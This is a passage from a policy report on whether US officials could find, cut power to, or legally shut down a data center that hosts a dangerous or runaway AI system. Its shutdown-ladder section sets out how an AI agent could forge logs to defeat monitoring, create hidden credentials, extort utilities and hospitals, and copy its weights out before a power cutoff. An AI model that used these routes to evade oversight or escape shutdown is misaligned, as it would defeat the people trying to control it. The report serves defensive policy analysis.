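That is a reasonable defense of the bill as a measure against smuggling, but the bill would do little in the two hard cases. The requirement applies to exports, so it wouldn't cover the Texas data center, and officials already know where that is. If the reseller's four servers had entered Singapore legally, they would pass every check, because they would be where they should be.

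### Satellites, power use and permits

Governments can learn a lot about a large data center without its owner's help. Satellite images show construction, substations, generators and rows of cooling units. Almost all the electricity a computer uses turns into heat, so an analyst who can identify the cooling units can estimate how much power the computers inside could draw, and from that roughly how many chips there are.

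Permits add details that a photograph cannot show. Applications for construction, grid connections and backup generators often give the size of the equipment, and they may appear months before the first chip arrives. But the applicant may be a subsidiary or a property developer, so officials may know about a new site for some time before they know who will use it.

Utilities can continuously measure the power a site draws from the grid, but a developer with its own gas turbines could run a large cluster that barely appeared in the utility's data. The turbines themselves are easy to detect in other ways. In April 2025, the Southern Environmental Law Center published aerial thermal images of xAI's data center in Memphis. They showed 33 turbines giving off heat, although the company had applied for permits for only 15.

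Officials could learn a lot about the Texas developer's site by observing it from outside. They could learn its size, where its power lines enter and how many generators it has, which they would need to know before trying to shut it down. They still could not tell which model was running. Power data might help them distinguish serving from training, because power use for serving tends to follow users' daily routines and power use for a long training run does not, but the developer could disguise the pattern by giving idle chips pointless work.

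The rented servers, by contrast, could sit among other tenants' machines in a colocation data center. *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies* (Shah and Feldman, 2026) points out that even American and Chinese companies lease space in the same buildings. By Parshall's figures, 32 H100s draw about 52 kilowatts, roughly a quarter of one percent of a 20-megawatt building's power. Satellite images and utility meter readings would show only an ordinary data center with many tenants.

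## Can power and land permits restrain a developer?

Building a large data center in the United States requires permission from several authorities, most of which can refuse. Local councils have often refused since 2025, usually because of electricity, water or noise. A refusal can delay a developer's next site but rarely affects one already running. Almost none of the officials involved are responsible for AI safety.

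### The permissions one site needs

Suppose a company wants to build a 500-megawatt data center, enough for 300,000 to 400,000 H100s, on private farmland near an American city. It usually needs four permissions, plus a lease if the land is federal:

| Permission | Who grants it | Usual time | Once the site is running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zoning and building permits | City or county | Months to more than a year | The owner can usually carry on even if the rules change |
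| Water | City utility or state agency | Weeks to more than a year | The utility or state can ration water in a drought |
| Air permit for generators and turbines | State agency, overseen by the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) | About a year for a large source | The agency can revoke it for violations |
| Grid connection | Utility, overseen by state regulators | Often several years | Disconnection is a separate, faster power |
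| Federal land lease | The agency that manages the land | Varies with the environmental review | The agency can end the lease on the terms in the contract |

Zoning comes first because a council usually has to rezone farmland before anyone can put an industrial building on it. Most local moratoria apply at this stage. Edmond, Oklahoma, will not accept rezoning or building-permit applications for new or expanded data centers until June 30, 2027 (Greenwood, 2026, *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash*). A later zoning change rarely closes a lawful business that is already operating.

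Restricting water could have a quicker effect, since a site cooled by evaporation cannot run for long without it. But operators can store water or install closed-loop systems, which reuse it. *The Urgent Case Against Data Centers* (2026), a report by the campaign group Food & Water Watch, disputes the industry's claim that closed-loop systems consume no water, and puts their losses at up to a quarter of their volume per month. Even with those losses, rationing would hurt a closed-loop site less than one cooled by evaporation.

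The air permit covers the engines that burn fuel at the site. Revoking it would stop the turbines, but the computers could keep running on grid power. If a polluter's emissions are an imminent danger to health, the Clean Air Act also lets the EPA order it to stop for up to 60 days without going to court. The danger would have to come from the exhaust, not the AI model.

The grid connection often takes longest. *The AI Boom Is Stressing the Grid* (2026), from the American environmental group NRDC, notes that companies sometimes wait years because utilities have so many requests.

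A federal lease is the only one of the five that would let the government set conditions as a landlord. A lease could require the tenant to let inspectors in or to stop a model on request, but most developers build on private land. President Biden's January 2025 order on AI infrastructure provided for security evaluations of models developed on leased federal land, until President Trump revoked it that July.

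### Moratoria and blocked projects

Nearly 500 towns, cities and counties had paused or banned data centers by October 2026, according to Denver7's *Nearly 500 communities across the country have paused data centers* (2026). *California cities pull the plug on data centers* (Ortiz, 2026) reports that officials in California alone had passed or proposed at least 26 local measures since June. Greenwood reports that voters favored tighter controls in 46 of the 47 local ballots held by November 4.

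Opponents have stopped some large projects. In July 2026 the developer QTS abandoned a 2,100-acre site near the Manassas battlefield in Virginia after protests and lawsuits, according to S&P Global (2026). Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) counted at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, that local opposition had blocked or delayed in three months. The group's total for all of 2025 was $156 billion, according to The Online Citizen's *Data center opposition blocks US$130 billion in projects* (2026).

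States have moved more slowly. Data Center Watch found proposals for statewide moratoria in 14 states early in the year, and Maine came within one House vote of adopting one. In July, New York became the first state to impose one, though only on the largest data centers. *State and Federal Legislative Wave Reshaping Data Center Industry* (2026), a survey by the law firm McGuireWoods, reports that Texas halted new grid connections for data centers until its grid operator completed an audit. Pennsylvania made local consent a condition of state permits. Governors and lawmakers elsewhere have hesitated to copy New York, according to *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026).

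Local moratoria have had little effect on the total amount of construction. The research firm SemiAnalysis checked planned data centers one by one against more than 300 of them, according to Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects*. The areas with moratoria had about 21 gigawatts of planned capacity, but only three projects, totaling 2.3 gigawatts, were likely to be delayed. Most moratoria didn't affect planned projects because they did not cover the site, applied to a permit the developer did not need, or came at the wrong time. For comparison, SemiAnalysis expected 38 gigawatts to come online in 2027. Its count leaves out a pause by Texas's environmental regulator, which could matter a good deal because the state has so many data centers.

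The two counts differ partly because Data Center Watch includes projects stopped by lawsuits, protests or a council's refusal, while SemiAnalysis considered only what moratoria would do. Many blocked proposals may also have been early plans that their developers could take elsewhere. Some moratoria had no projects to stop. Boise, Idaho, had no applications for "mega data centers" when it banned them in November.

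Permits are also only one of several causes of delay. Up to half the data centers due to open worldwide in 2026 could be late, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026), which cites shortages of power and grid equipment as well as local opposition.

### The xAI turbines

Elon Musk's AI company xAI, now part of SpaceX, has relied on gas turbines near Memphis without air permits, arguing that it did not need them. Members of the public discovered 35 turbines at its first Memphis data center within months of the site's announcement in June 2024, according to Earthjustice's *60-Day Notice of Intent to Sue xAI*.

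xAI put the computers for its second data center, Colossus 2, in Memphis and the turbines just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. In July 2025 Mississippi's environmental regulator told the company that these turbines needed no permit because they sat on trailers and each would stay for less than a year. The EPA later ruled that such turbines do need permits. Nearly two weeks after that ruling, a drone with a thermal camera filmed some of the Southaven turbines running, according to Earthjustice's *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn’t Harm Our Communities*.

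In March 2026 Mississippi approved another 41 turbines, as Floodlight's *Mississippi regulators greenlight xAI’s Southaven power plant despite strong public opposition* reported. The NAACP, a civil rights organization, sued in April over 27 turbines that still had no permit, and in May asked the judge to stop xAI from running unpermitted turbines while the case continued.

The federal government sided with xAI in the Southaven lawsuit. The Justice Department, Mississippi's governor and the Pentagon's chief AI officer asked the court to dismiss the case (Route Fifty, *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk's xAI in Southaven lawsuit*, 2026), and the head of the EPA backed the request in July (Kanu and Wittenberg, *EPA joins DOJ's legal defense of Musk's xAI*, 2026). In October, xAI told an appeals court that the US military was relying on its Grok model "for targeting operations in an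 ongoing military conflict" (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *xAI Tells Court Military Uses Grok for Targeting*, 2026).

The trial judge rejected the Justice Department's request on October 19 and xAI's motion to dismiss on October 30. In the second ruling, the judge held that the turbines were not exempt as "mobile sources" (Stan, 2026, *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*). The judge let the case go forward without deciding whether xAI had broken the law.

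The plant kept growing during the dispute. Route Fifty reports that xAI started with 18 turbines in summer 2025 and had 57 by June 2026. Engadget's *SpaceXAI says it will take a year* (2026) reports that the company later put the number of unpermitted turbines at 69 and agreed with the state to remove them between August 2026 and July 2027. A new, permitted 1.2-gigawatt plant will replace them.

The possible fines are too small to force a shutdown. The NAACP is seeking up to $124,426 a day for each violation. If the court counted each of the 27 turbines in the lawsuit as one continuing violation, the maximum would be about $3.4 million a day. Those turbines can generate 495 megawatts. Scientific American reports an estimate by the energy-data firm Cleanview that AI data centers earn $10 million to $12 million a year per megawatt. At that rate, 495 megawatts of computing would bring in $14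 million to $16 million a day. xAI's actual revenue may be quite different, but a company earning anything like that could pay the maximum fine and keep most of its revenue.

The case is weaker evidence about what a determined government could do, because a private group was trying to stop the turbines while state and federal officials defended them. If the EPA had joined the plaintiffs, the judge might have been readier to order a halt. Even then, the order would have covered only the turbines, so any computers with another source of power could have kept working.

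### Washington's drive to build faster

The federal government has mostly tried to remove obstacles to construction. On April 20, 2026, President Trump issued five determinations under the Defense Production Act. The broadest for construction, the White House's *Presidential Determination Pursuant to Section 303 of the Defense Production Act* (2026), declares large-scale energy infrastructure essential to national defense and attributes its shortage to "financing risks, regulatory delays, and market barriers." It authorizes the Energy Department to buy equipment, commit to future purchases and finance projects, including their site preparation and permitting.

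The determination does not mention data centers or override any state or local permit requirement, so a county could still refuse to rezone a field for one. Foley & Lardner's *Defense Production Act Determinations Could Reshape Domestic Energy and Infrastructure Strategy* (2026) notes that the determination does not directly require companies to do anything. But federal money could shorten developers' wait for power, which is one of the longest they face.

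Congress has concentrated on who pays for grid upgrades. In September 2026 the House voted 417 to 3 to pass the Ratepayer Protection Act, which would make data centers pay for them (Hale, 2026, *Bill to make AI data centers pay for power grid upgrades*). Around the same time, *AI regulation stalls in Congress as House votes on data center costs* (St. George, 2026) reported that no vote on regulating AI itself was likely soon.

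The House bill then needed the Senate's approval, and senators soon unveiled a broader bipartisan bill. The Senate bill would speed up permits for power plants and transmission lines (Harder, 2026, *Data centers face a sweeping new power regime*). In return, new data centers of 20 megawatts or more would have to cover the extra costs they impose on the power system. States could also ration electricity among data centers or make them accept limits on how much they use. Environmentalists object that the faster permits would help developers build more gas-powered sites (Chow, 2026, *Congress’s Permitting Bill Is a ‘Massive Giveaway’*).

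### Using permits against a runaway project

Refusing a permit could prevent an unwilling developer from expanding at a particular site. It would do nothing about a system that had already escaped, since its copies would be running in buildings that already have permits. Timing would also limit the effect. Memphis adopted a 135-day pause in October 2026, after its council split 6–6 on an 18-month one, and Colossus 2 was already there by then. Axios gives typical build times of 12 to 18 months, so a 135-day pause would lengthen a project that had not yet started by between a quarter and a little over a third.

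The officials who grant permits also have little basis for judging which project is dangerous. The concerns listed in Memphis's draft law include electricity demand, backup generators, water, traffic, noise and air quality. A data center training a risky model affects its neighbors in much the same way as one storing video, and a council that rejected it because of the model would probably have a weak legal case.

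A developer can also move. Bans are mostly in metropolitan areas, while more new facilities are going to rural ones (Tilton 2026, *Most Data Center Bans Are in Metro Areas*). xAI only had to cross a state line to find a regulator that would exempt its turbines. The national halt that Food & Water Watch wants would prevent such moves, but if it applied only to new projects, those already under construction could still open. SemiAnalysis forecasts 38 gigawatts for 2027, 20 times what OpenAI was using at the end of 2025.

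A developer that moved abroad would escape American permits, though in some countries it would need a US export license for its chips. It would still need land and power, and the host government might be either more or less willing to refuse them.

An industry official told Harder that tougher terms at home might encourage some developers to build their own power systems and stay off the grid altogether. No utility could then stop those sites by disconnecting them.

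## Could the authorities cut the electricity to a running data center?

A utility can disconnect a data center from the public grid in a fraction of a second. But US officials have no clear legal power to make it do so because of what an AI model is doing, and most large data centers have generators that would keep the computers running. Colgan and colleagues, writing for Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab, conclude that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully use a grid cutoff to stop a rogue system as quickly as an emergency would require. They think officials would have to go to court if the companies involved did not act voluntarily, and they call a grid cutoff "at best a weak backstop".

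### The last of six steps

Colgan and colleagues arrange the possible responses to an out-of-control system as a ladder, with a power cutoff last because it is the bluntest and most costly. Every step has its own way of failing:

| Step | Who would act | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Monitor the system and detect the problem | Developer, or the company using the model | The system hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely enough |
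| 2. Disconnect it from networks voluntarily and revoke its credentials | Developer, cloud provider | The system holds passwords or accounts that no human knows about |
| 3. Shut down the model | Developer | Copies are already running on machines the developer does not control |
| 4. Shut down the facility | Data center operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised; a court order could overcome a refusal but would take time |
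| 5. Force network firms to disconnect the site | Network carriers, internet exchanges, colocation company | Officials must reach many private firms, a single missed connection is a problem, and the legal powers are unsuitable, untested or both |
| 6. Cut off grid electricity | Utility, grid operator, government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the system uses computers abroad |

The first two steps already show signs of trouble. AI agents in tests may have been able to get around monitoring, and some have obtained and used credentials without their operators' knowledge.

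The paper's example is the mid-sized firm's cyber-operations agent, whose false logs defeat monitoring and which the original developer cannot shut down. Revoking its credentials also fails because it has created new ones under the firm's real billing account, and nobody has a full list of what it can access. By then the agent has broken into utilities and hospital systems and is extracting payments disguised as consulting fees. The colocation company could still switch off the rented racks, and a judge could order it to do so, whereas cutting grid power would also black out every other tenant.

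Colgan and colleagues chose the case of a moderately dangerous system on identifiable hardware because they think a power cutoff would be most wanted there. They expect that officials might quickly disregard legal obstacles in a civilization-threatening emergency, while nobody would cut a building's power over a minor incident.

Several of the earlier steps could also fail together, because a capable AI system might both manipulate the people who would order a shutdown and sabotage the computers that would carry it out. Gruetzemacher proposes giving humans direct control of rapid physical shutdown mechanisms for energy infrastructure, which would help against such sabotage.

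### Who controls the switch

The data center's operator controls the breakers inside the site and the equipment that switches the computers between grid and backup power. The local utility controls the lines and breakers outside. A grid operator above the utility balances supply and demand across a region and can tell utilities to reduce demand in an emergency. In Northern Virginia, which has one of the world's largest concentrations of data centers, the utility is Dominion Energy and the grid operator is PJM, whose territory covers all or part of 13 states and Washington, D.C.

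Utilities already disconnect some customers when demand threatens to exceed supply, to prevent a wider blackout. Engineers call this load shedding, and the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the grid's reliability standards, requires grid operators to have plans for it.

The switching itself takes almost no time. In a July 2026 accident, Dominion's equipment isolated a damaged high-voltage line within a twentieth of a second (three cycles of the alternating current), according to preliminary findings in *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event*, published with Wharton (2026). A large data center may have more than one grid connection, so the utility would have to disconnect them all.

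Outside a shortage, utilities generally disconnect customers under terms of service that state regulators approve, for reasons such as unpaid bills or dangerous equipment. A misbehaving AI model would not normally be one of those reasons. A utility that cut off a paying customer without a legal reason could expect a lawsuit, so its managers would probably want a court order first. Judges can issue temporary orders within hours in urgent cases, but officials would need evidence ready and would need to know which companies to name.

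It is also unclear which federal agency would take charge. The American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026), a report on protecting AI infrastructure from attack, found that no agency is responsible for leading a national response when someone targets data centers, because the government does not classify them as a separate critical infrastructure sector. Draft NERC rules would require data center owners and operators to register if a site uses 50 megawatts or more and connects at high voltage. Officials would then know whom to call about most frontier-scale sites, but registration would not give them the power to shut one down.

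### What section 202(c) allows

The federal government's main emergency power over electricity is section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act. It lets the energy secretary require whatever "generation, delivery, interchange, or transmission of electric energy" would best meet an emergency caused by a sudden rise in demand, a shortage of electricity or of equipment to generate or transmit it, or "other causes".

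The Energy Department used this power on data centers several times in 2026. In January, during a winter storm, it let the Texas grid operator, ERCOT, direct data centers and other large customers to run their backup generators, according to the department's *Federal Power Act Section 202(c): ERCOT 202-26-01* (2026). Energy Central's *DOE expands use of emergency orders amid winter freeze* reported that the department also let some power plants exceed their emissions limits that month. The department gave PJM similar authority over backup generators in January, and again during hot weather in May and the summer.

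The department issued these orders quickly. PJM asked for help on May 17, and the department issued Order No. 202-26-23 (2026) the next day. The summer order took three days, according to The Energy Mag's *DOE Lets PJM Tap AI Data Center Backup Power During Heat Wave* (2026). When PJM asked for an extension on July 3, the department granted it the same day in *PJM Interconnection, L.L.C. Order No. 202-26-33A Regarding Backup Generation Resources* (2026). The department can therefore act within hours when a grid operator requests an order and the legal basis is familiar.

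But these orders let grid operators move data centers onto the centers' own generators so that homes could have the grid's electricity. None required a utility to stop a data center's computers, and a rogue model in one of those buildings would have kept running. The department has estimated that the country has more than 35 gigawatts of unused backup generation, according to Click2Houston's *US Department of Energy issues emergency order for backup resources* (2026). That is about 18 times the power OpenAI was using at the end of 2025, although much of the backup generation belongs to other kinds of business.

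A government lawyer might argue that a dangerous AI system falls under "other causes". But the phrase ends a list of problems with electricity supply, so a judge would probably read it as covering similar problems. Even if the judge accepted that there was an emergency, the law authorizes the secretary to require the supply of electricity and has no provision for denying it to a particular customer. The argument would be stronger if the system were attacking power plants or the grid, because the secretary could then point to a real threat to supply.

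Section 202(c) is a poor fit for shutting down a data center, though a president might look for that power in broader emergency statutes. Some in industry want to use 202(c) for the opposite purpose. In Bloomberg Government's *Trump's Energy Emergency Enables Urgent Infrastructure Moves* (2025), a nuclear industry executive urged the government to use it to force utilities to connect new reactors and large customers without the usual wait.

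### The Texas curtailment law

Texas has gone further than the federal government in requiring the equipment needed to cut power to a data center. During a winter storm in February 2021, utilities cut off millions of homes while large industrial customers nearby kept running. The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 6*, passed in 2025, lets the state include large customers in such cuts.

The Texas law's mandatory shutoff program covers customers that use at least 75 megawatts and connect to the state's grid from January 2026, according to Utility Dive. They must install shutoff equipment before they can connect, and utilities can disconnect them during load shedding. The law firm Pillsbury notes that critical industrial and natural gas facilities are exempt. The utility should confer with the customer before disconnecting it, where feasible, according to Butler Snow's *Texas Legislature Adopts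 New Law Regarding Large Load Interconnection and Operation*.

Before it reaches that stage, ERCOT can have the utility tell a large customer either to run its backup generators or to use less power. It can do this once it has used nearly all the help it can buy on the electricity market. A data center with full fuel tanks would probably choose the generators.

Texas regulators have also applied the idea to a data center that sits beside a wind farm and so doesn't have to take all its power from the grid. *Texas approves AI data center co-location next to wind farm* (Wilden, 2026) reports that their July 2026 order requires the site to cut its demand rapidly in a grid emergency and could become a template for similar projects.

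These powers apply only when the grid is short of electricity, and the shutoff requirement does not cover the many data centers that connected before 2026. But if Texas lawmakers authorized an AI shutdown order, the utilities serving newer sites would already have the equipment to carry it out.

### When data centers dropped off the grid

Three accidents in Virginia show what happens when large data centers suddenly stop using the grid:

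| Date | Demand that moved to backup power | How long it stayed off the grid |
|---|---|---|
| July 10, 2024 | About 1,500 megawatts | Hours, for about 1,260 megawatts of it |
| February 17, 2025 | About 1,500 megawatts | Not reported |
| July 22, 2026 | About 3,800 megawatts | Up to 30 minutes |

The 2024 accident began when a lightning arrester failed on a 230-kilovolt line. Automatic controls repeatedly tried to restore the line, causing six short circuits in 82 seconds. Each one made the local voltage dip for less than a tenth of a second. According to NERC's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*, the data centers' own protection systems disconnected them, not utility equipment.

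When the voltage dips, the site's batteries take over instantly, though some sites use a heavy spinning flywheel instead. After a single dip, a battery system normally returns the computers to the grid almost at once. But many sites count the dips, and after about three within a minute, they stay on backup power until someone switches them back by hand. In 2024 the third dip came 16 seconds after the first, and most of the lasting drop in demand happened then.

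The July 2026 accident was the largest of its kind in PJM's history. A wire pulled loose from its fitting at 7:56 a.m., and data centers using 2,970 megawatts disconnected from the grid. The drop in demand raised the voltage, which caused data centers using another 1,099 megawatts to disconnect. PJM puts the total at about 3,800 megawatts, twice what OpenAI was using at the end of 2025.

These incidents were accidental, but the backup equipment would respond in much the same way if a utility cut the line deliberately. Power Magazine points out that the resulting trouble on the grid does not appear as a problem in a data center's own event log. The incidents do not show how long the data centers could have run without the grid, because it was soon available again and the owners were free to buy more fuel.

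A large cutoff could also disturb everyone else's electricity. In July 2026 the grid's frequency rose from its normal 60 hertz to 60.092, and PJM took nine minutes to bring the imbalance back within its limit. Disconnecting one 100-megawatt site would cause little trouble, but before disconnecting several gigawatts at once, officials would need to warn the grid operator so that power plants could reduce their output at the same time.

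PJM thinks data centers disconnect from the grid too readily, and NERC expects to have standards in 2027 that require them to stay connected through brief voltage dips. The standards should prevent accidents like these, but data centers could still start their generators after a real cutoff.

### How long the fuel would last

Suppose a utility disconnects a site that uses 100 megawatts, including cooling, and has enough diesel generators to supply all of it. A US gallon of diesel contains about 40 kilowatt-hours of heat, and a large generator turns a little over a third of that into electricity, or about 14 kilowatt-hours. The site would therefore burn roughly 70 gallons per megawatt-hour:

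100 megawatts × 70 gallons per megawatt-hour = 7,000 gallons per hour

The amount of fuel on site varies, but a supply for one or two days is a common planning target. The table uses illustrative tank sizes and shows what would happen if the operator switched off some of the computers to save fuel:

| Fuel on site | Running at 100 megawatts | At 10 megawatts | At 1 megawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 84,000 gallons | 12 hours | 5 days | 50 days |
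| 168,000 gallons | 1 day | 10 days | 100 days |
| 336,000 gallons | 2 days | 20 days | 200 days |

To keep training a frontier model, an operator would need most of its chips and would run out of fuel quickly. But it could last for months if it only ran a finished model. By Parshall's figures, one megawatt supports about 600 H100s, enough to run many copies of a model. The operator could run one or two generators near full power and leave the rest off, if staff could pump fuel between the tanks.

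Fuel deliveries could keep the generators running indefinitely. If a road tanker carries 8,000 gallons, the site would need about 21 deliveries a day at full power, but only one every five days or so at one megawatt. Police could easily stop such frequent deliveries if they had a legal basis, but they could more easily miss an occasional one.

Data centers may also come to use their generators more routinely. Wellinghoff, Baclig and Kaun (2026), in *The AI boom could shift diesel generators from backup to everyday use*, warn that this would bring nearby residents more noise and pollution. All three work for a company that sells energy storage, so they have a commercial interest in alternatives to diesel. If the shift happens, more sites will already have regular fuel deliveries when a confrontation starts.

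A data center with its own gas turbines gets a continuous supply of fuel from a pipeline, rather than from a tank that can run out. The xAI turbines in the Southaven lawsuit could power nearly five sites the size of this one. If such a site needed no power from the grid, an order to the electric utility would not shut it down. Officials would have to cut off the gas, which would mean dealing with a different company under different laws, or send someone to switch off the turbines.

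### Systems that can move

Colgan and colleagues limit their analysis to systems that cannot quickly re-establish themselves elsewhere. They warn that some agents already seem able to move rapidly to almost any device. Cutting the power is unlikely to work if a system can move before officials detect it and issue an order.

The weights of a leading open model, at about one terabyte (8 trillion bits), would take a little over 13 minutes to copy over a connection that carries 10 billion bits per second. Even an energy order issued on the day of the request would probably come too late to stop the transfer. To escape, however, the system would also need suitable chips at the other end.

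A grid cutoff would also give warning without stopping the system immediately. Backup power would keep the computers and network equipment running, so the system could use the remaining hours to copy itself out. Officials would therefore want to cut the network connections before the electricity. This is the fifth step of the ladder, and missing even one connection could let the system get out.

Some AI services would survive the loss of a building without having to escape. Operators protect important systems from disasters by spreading them across several data centers, sometimes hundreds of miles apart. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) says the most powerful AI systems run on many computers and have "no single plug to pull".

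A large training run at a single site is a better target, because few other places have enough chips to continue it. If the site depended on diesel and nobody delivered more, the run would stop within a day or two. The developer would still have the weights it had saved and could resume training from them once power returned.

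## Can a US president order a shutdown or seize a data center under existing law?

No federal statute plainly authorizes the president to order the shutdown of an AI model or a data center. Several general emergency laws come close, and government lawyers would probably combine them. But Congress wrote most of them to make industry produce things or to cut off foreign enemies, so they are not well suited to forcing an unwilling American company to stop.

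Apart from export controls and the energy secretary's power under section 202(c), the main possibilities are:

| Power | What must come first | What it allows | Could it stop a data center? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act, priority orders | A national defense need | The government's order goes ahead of other customers' | Only by crowding out other work |
| Defense Production Act, allocation | A national defense need, normally a shortage | Directing how companies use materials, services and facilities | Arguably, but no court has decided |
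| International Emergency Economic Powers Act | A declared emergency over a threat from abroad | Blocking property and transactions with a foreign link | Yes for a foreign operator, doubtful for an American one |
| Wartime communications powers (47 U.S.C. 606) | A proclaimed war or threat of war, for wired networks | Closing or taking over communications facilities | Its network links, but probably not its chips |
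| Court injunction | A legal claim and evidence of imminent harm | Ordering named people to stop | Yes, if the government can show they are breaking a law |
| Seizure without a statute | Nothing the courts have defined | Taking possession of the site | Probably unlawful since 1952 |

### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act gives a president the best legal argument for stopping an ordinary American company. Congress passed it during the Korean War to direct private industry toward military needs. It lets the government compel companies in two main ways, as the law professor Rozenshtein explains in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* (2026).

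A priority order makes a company fill the government's order before anyone else's. Federal agencies use these orders routinely, including for software. A priority order can't direct a company to stop a training run, but the government could in theory crowd one out by using such an order to buy all of a cluster's capacity for its own work.

The other is much broader. The president can require a company to accept a contract, and can allocate "materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions he considers necessary for national defense. A data center counts as a facility because the Act's definition covers most buildings and the services connected with using them. The closest thing in the Act to a shutdown power is an allocation order, which under Commerce Department regulations can require a company to stop or reduce production of an item, or forbid it to use particular facilities.

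The government has closed an industry this way before. In October 1942 the War Production Board used an earlier allocation law with very similar wording to shut nonessential gold mines, so that their workers and equipment could go to mines producing metals for the war.

The Act would be harder to apply to a runaway AI project, because the regulations generally reserve allocation for shortages that priority orders cannot solve. Officials could argue that the military needed the chips. If the system were attacking power stations, they could instead cite the Act's definition of national defense, which includes protecting critical infrastructure. They would have a weaker case against a developer that was training a dangerous model but had not yet harmed anyone.

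It is uncertain how a court would rule. Rozenshtein cites James Baker, a former chief judge of the military's highest appeals court, who found that presidents have barely used the allocation power since the Korean War. Under the "major questions" doctrine, courts also expect clear language from Congress before they accept a claim to sweeping power. The government could answer that Congress plainly meant this Act to direct the economy. Rozenshtein thinks a demand becomes harder to defend the more it differs from priority access to existing products, and closing a data center would be very different.

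Anyone who willfully disobeys an order commits a crime, but the maximum penalty is a $10,000 fine and a year in prison. The government can also ask a judge to enforce the order. The Act might work better on a developer's suppliers, because it protects companies that obey an order from liability. A cloud provider that switched off a customer's servers under a valid order would have a defense if the customer sued.

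The Defense Production Act is in force, but most of it will lapse on December 11, 2026, unless Congress renews it. The previous deadline was September 30, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). A stopgap funding bill moved the deadline to December, as shown in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026). The bill became law on September 2, according to GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. President Trump used the Act again in October, as Jeyaretnam reported in *Trump Invokes Defense Production Act to Boost Oil Production* (2026).

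A House bill would extend the Defense Production Act for five years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*. The budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense counts at least two lapses in the act over the last 40 years, including one in October and November 2025. During a lapse, agencies cannot issue new priority-rated contracts, according to the law firm Haynes Boone.

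### Emergency economic powers

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) gives much clearer authority to stop activity. After declaring a national emergency, the president can "prevent or prohibit" the use or transfer of property and transactions involving it. Presidents rely on it for most economic sanctions, and a willful violation can bring 20 years in prison.

However, the threat must come "in whole or substantial part" from outside the United States, and a foreign country or national must have an interest in the property. If a foreign shell company rented American servers to run a stolen model, both conditions would probably be met, and the president could block the company's property within hours. The cloud provider would then have to stop serving the company.

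With an American developer training in Texas, by contrast, the danger would come from inside the United States, even if government lawyers pointed to its foreign investors or customers. The government might be able to block the developer's sales abroad, but that would not stop the training run.

IEEPA also bars the president from restricting the exchange of "informational materials". In 2020 two federal judges relied partly on that exception when they blocked the Trump administration's restrictions on TikTok. A developer whose model mostly produces text would probably invoke the same exception.

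The Supreme Court narrowed the Act on February 20, 2026, in *Learning Resources v. Trump*, ruling 6–3 that the power to "regulate" imports does not include the power to impose tariffs. The ruling leaves the power to block property intact, so it would do little for the shell company. It would help the Texas developer more. Rozenshtein reads the decision as applying the major questions doctrine, and a president who closed an American data center because a foreign fund held shares in its owner would be claiming a broad power from a few general words.

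### Closing communications networks

Under 47 U.S.C. 606, a section of the Communications Act, the president can close any facility for wire communication, have its equipment removed or put a government department in control of it if he proclaims "a state or threat of war involving the United States". For radio, which could include a data center's satellite links, a proclaimed national emergency is enough. Congress extended the section to wired networks in January 1942, weeks after the attack on Pearl Harbor.

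This could help officials disconnect a site from the internet before an AI system there copied itself elsewhere. The legal definition of wire communication includes equipment and services used to transmit signals, so it seems to cover fiber lines and routers. It fits AI chips less well because they mainly perform calculations.

The requirement of a war or threat of war is a bigger problem. A president might satisfy it if a hostile state had stolen the model and was using it to attack American networks. An accident at an American company would not ordinarily qualify. No president has used the section to shut down part of the internet, so how far it applies there is debatable.

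### Going to court for an injunction

The Justice Department could instead ask a federal judge to order the developer to stop. A judge can issue a temporary restraining order without hearing the other side, though it normally lasts at most 14 days unless the judge extends it. The order can bind the developer's employees and anyone who knowingly helps them. People who disobey risk escalating fines and jail for contempt of court.

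The Justice Department would need to show that it was likely to win a legal claim, which would depend on what the system was doing. If the system was breaking into computers or stealing money, existing law would probably be enough. In April 2011 the department obtained a restraining order against the unknown operators of Coreflood, a malicious program that stole banking details. The judge allowed a replacement control server to send infected computers in the United States a command to stop running the program.

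Training a dangerous model in a private building is not in itself a federal offense, so the department would have much weaker legal grounds. It might rely on *In re Debs*, an 1895 decision in which the Supreme Court let the government obtain an injunction against a rail strike without a specific statute because the strike obstructed interstate commerce and the mail. A judge would have to stretch that precedent to cover a harm that had not yet happened.

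If agents had evidence of a crime, they could also get a search warrant and remove the servers. The FBI did this in 2009 at Core IP Networks, a Dallas hosting company, during a fraud investigation. The company complained that nearly 50 businesses had lost access to their email and data. A warrant would be more practical for seizing four rented servers than for seizing a site with 100,000 chips.

### The steel seizure of 1952

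A president who found all these laws too narrow might seize the data center without statutory authority. The leading precedent is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, in which the Supreme Court ruled against President Truman's seizure of steel mills.

On April 8, 1952, hours before steelworkers planned to strike, President Truman ordered Commerce Secretary Charles Sawyer to seize most of the country's steel mills. American troops were fighting in Korea, and Truman feared that a strike would cut off steel for weapons. Sawyer told the companies' presidents to keep running their mills for the government, and they complied under protest. Truman reported the seizure to Congress the next day, but Congress neither approved nor reversed it.

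The companies sued immediately. On April 30 a federal judge barred the government from continuing the seizure, and an appeals court suspended that order the same day. The Supreme Court heard the case in mid-May and ruled 6–3 against Truman on June 2, 55 days after the seizure. Justice Hugo Black wrote for the majority that the president's power must come from a statute or the Constitution, and that neither authorized the seizure. The workers then went on strike for 53 days.

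Justice Robert Jackson agreed with the result but wrote separately, and courts have relied on his opinion ever since. Jackson sorted presidential actions into three categories:

1. When Congress has authorized an action, the president's power is at its greatest.
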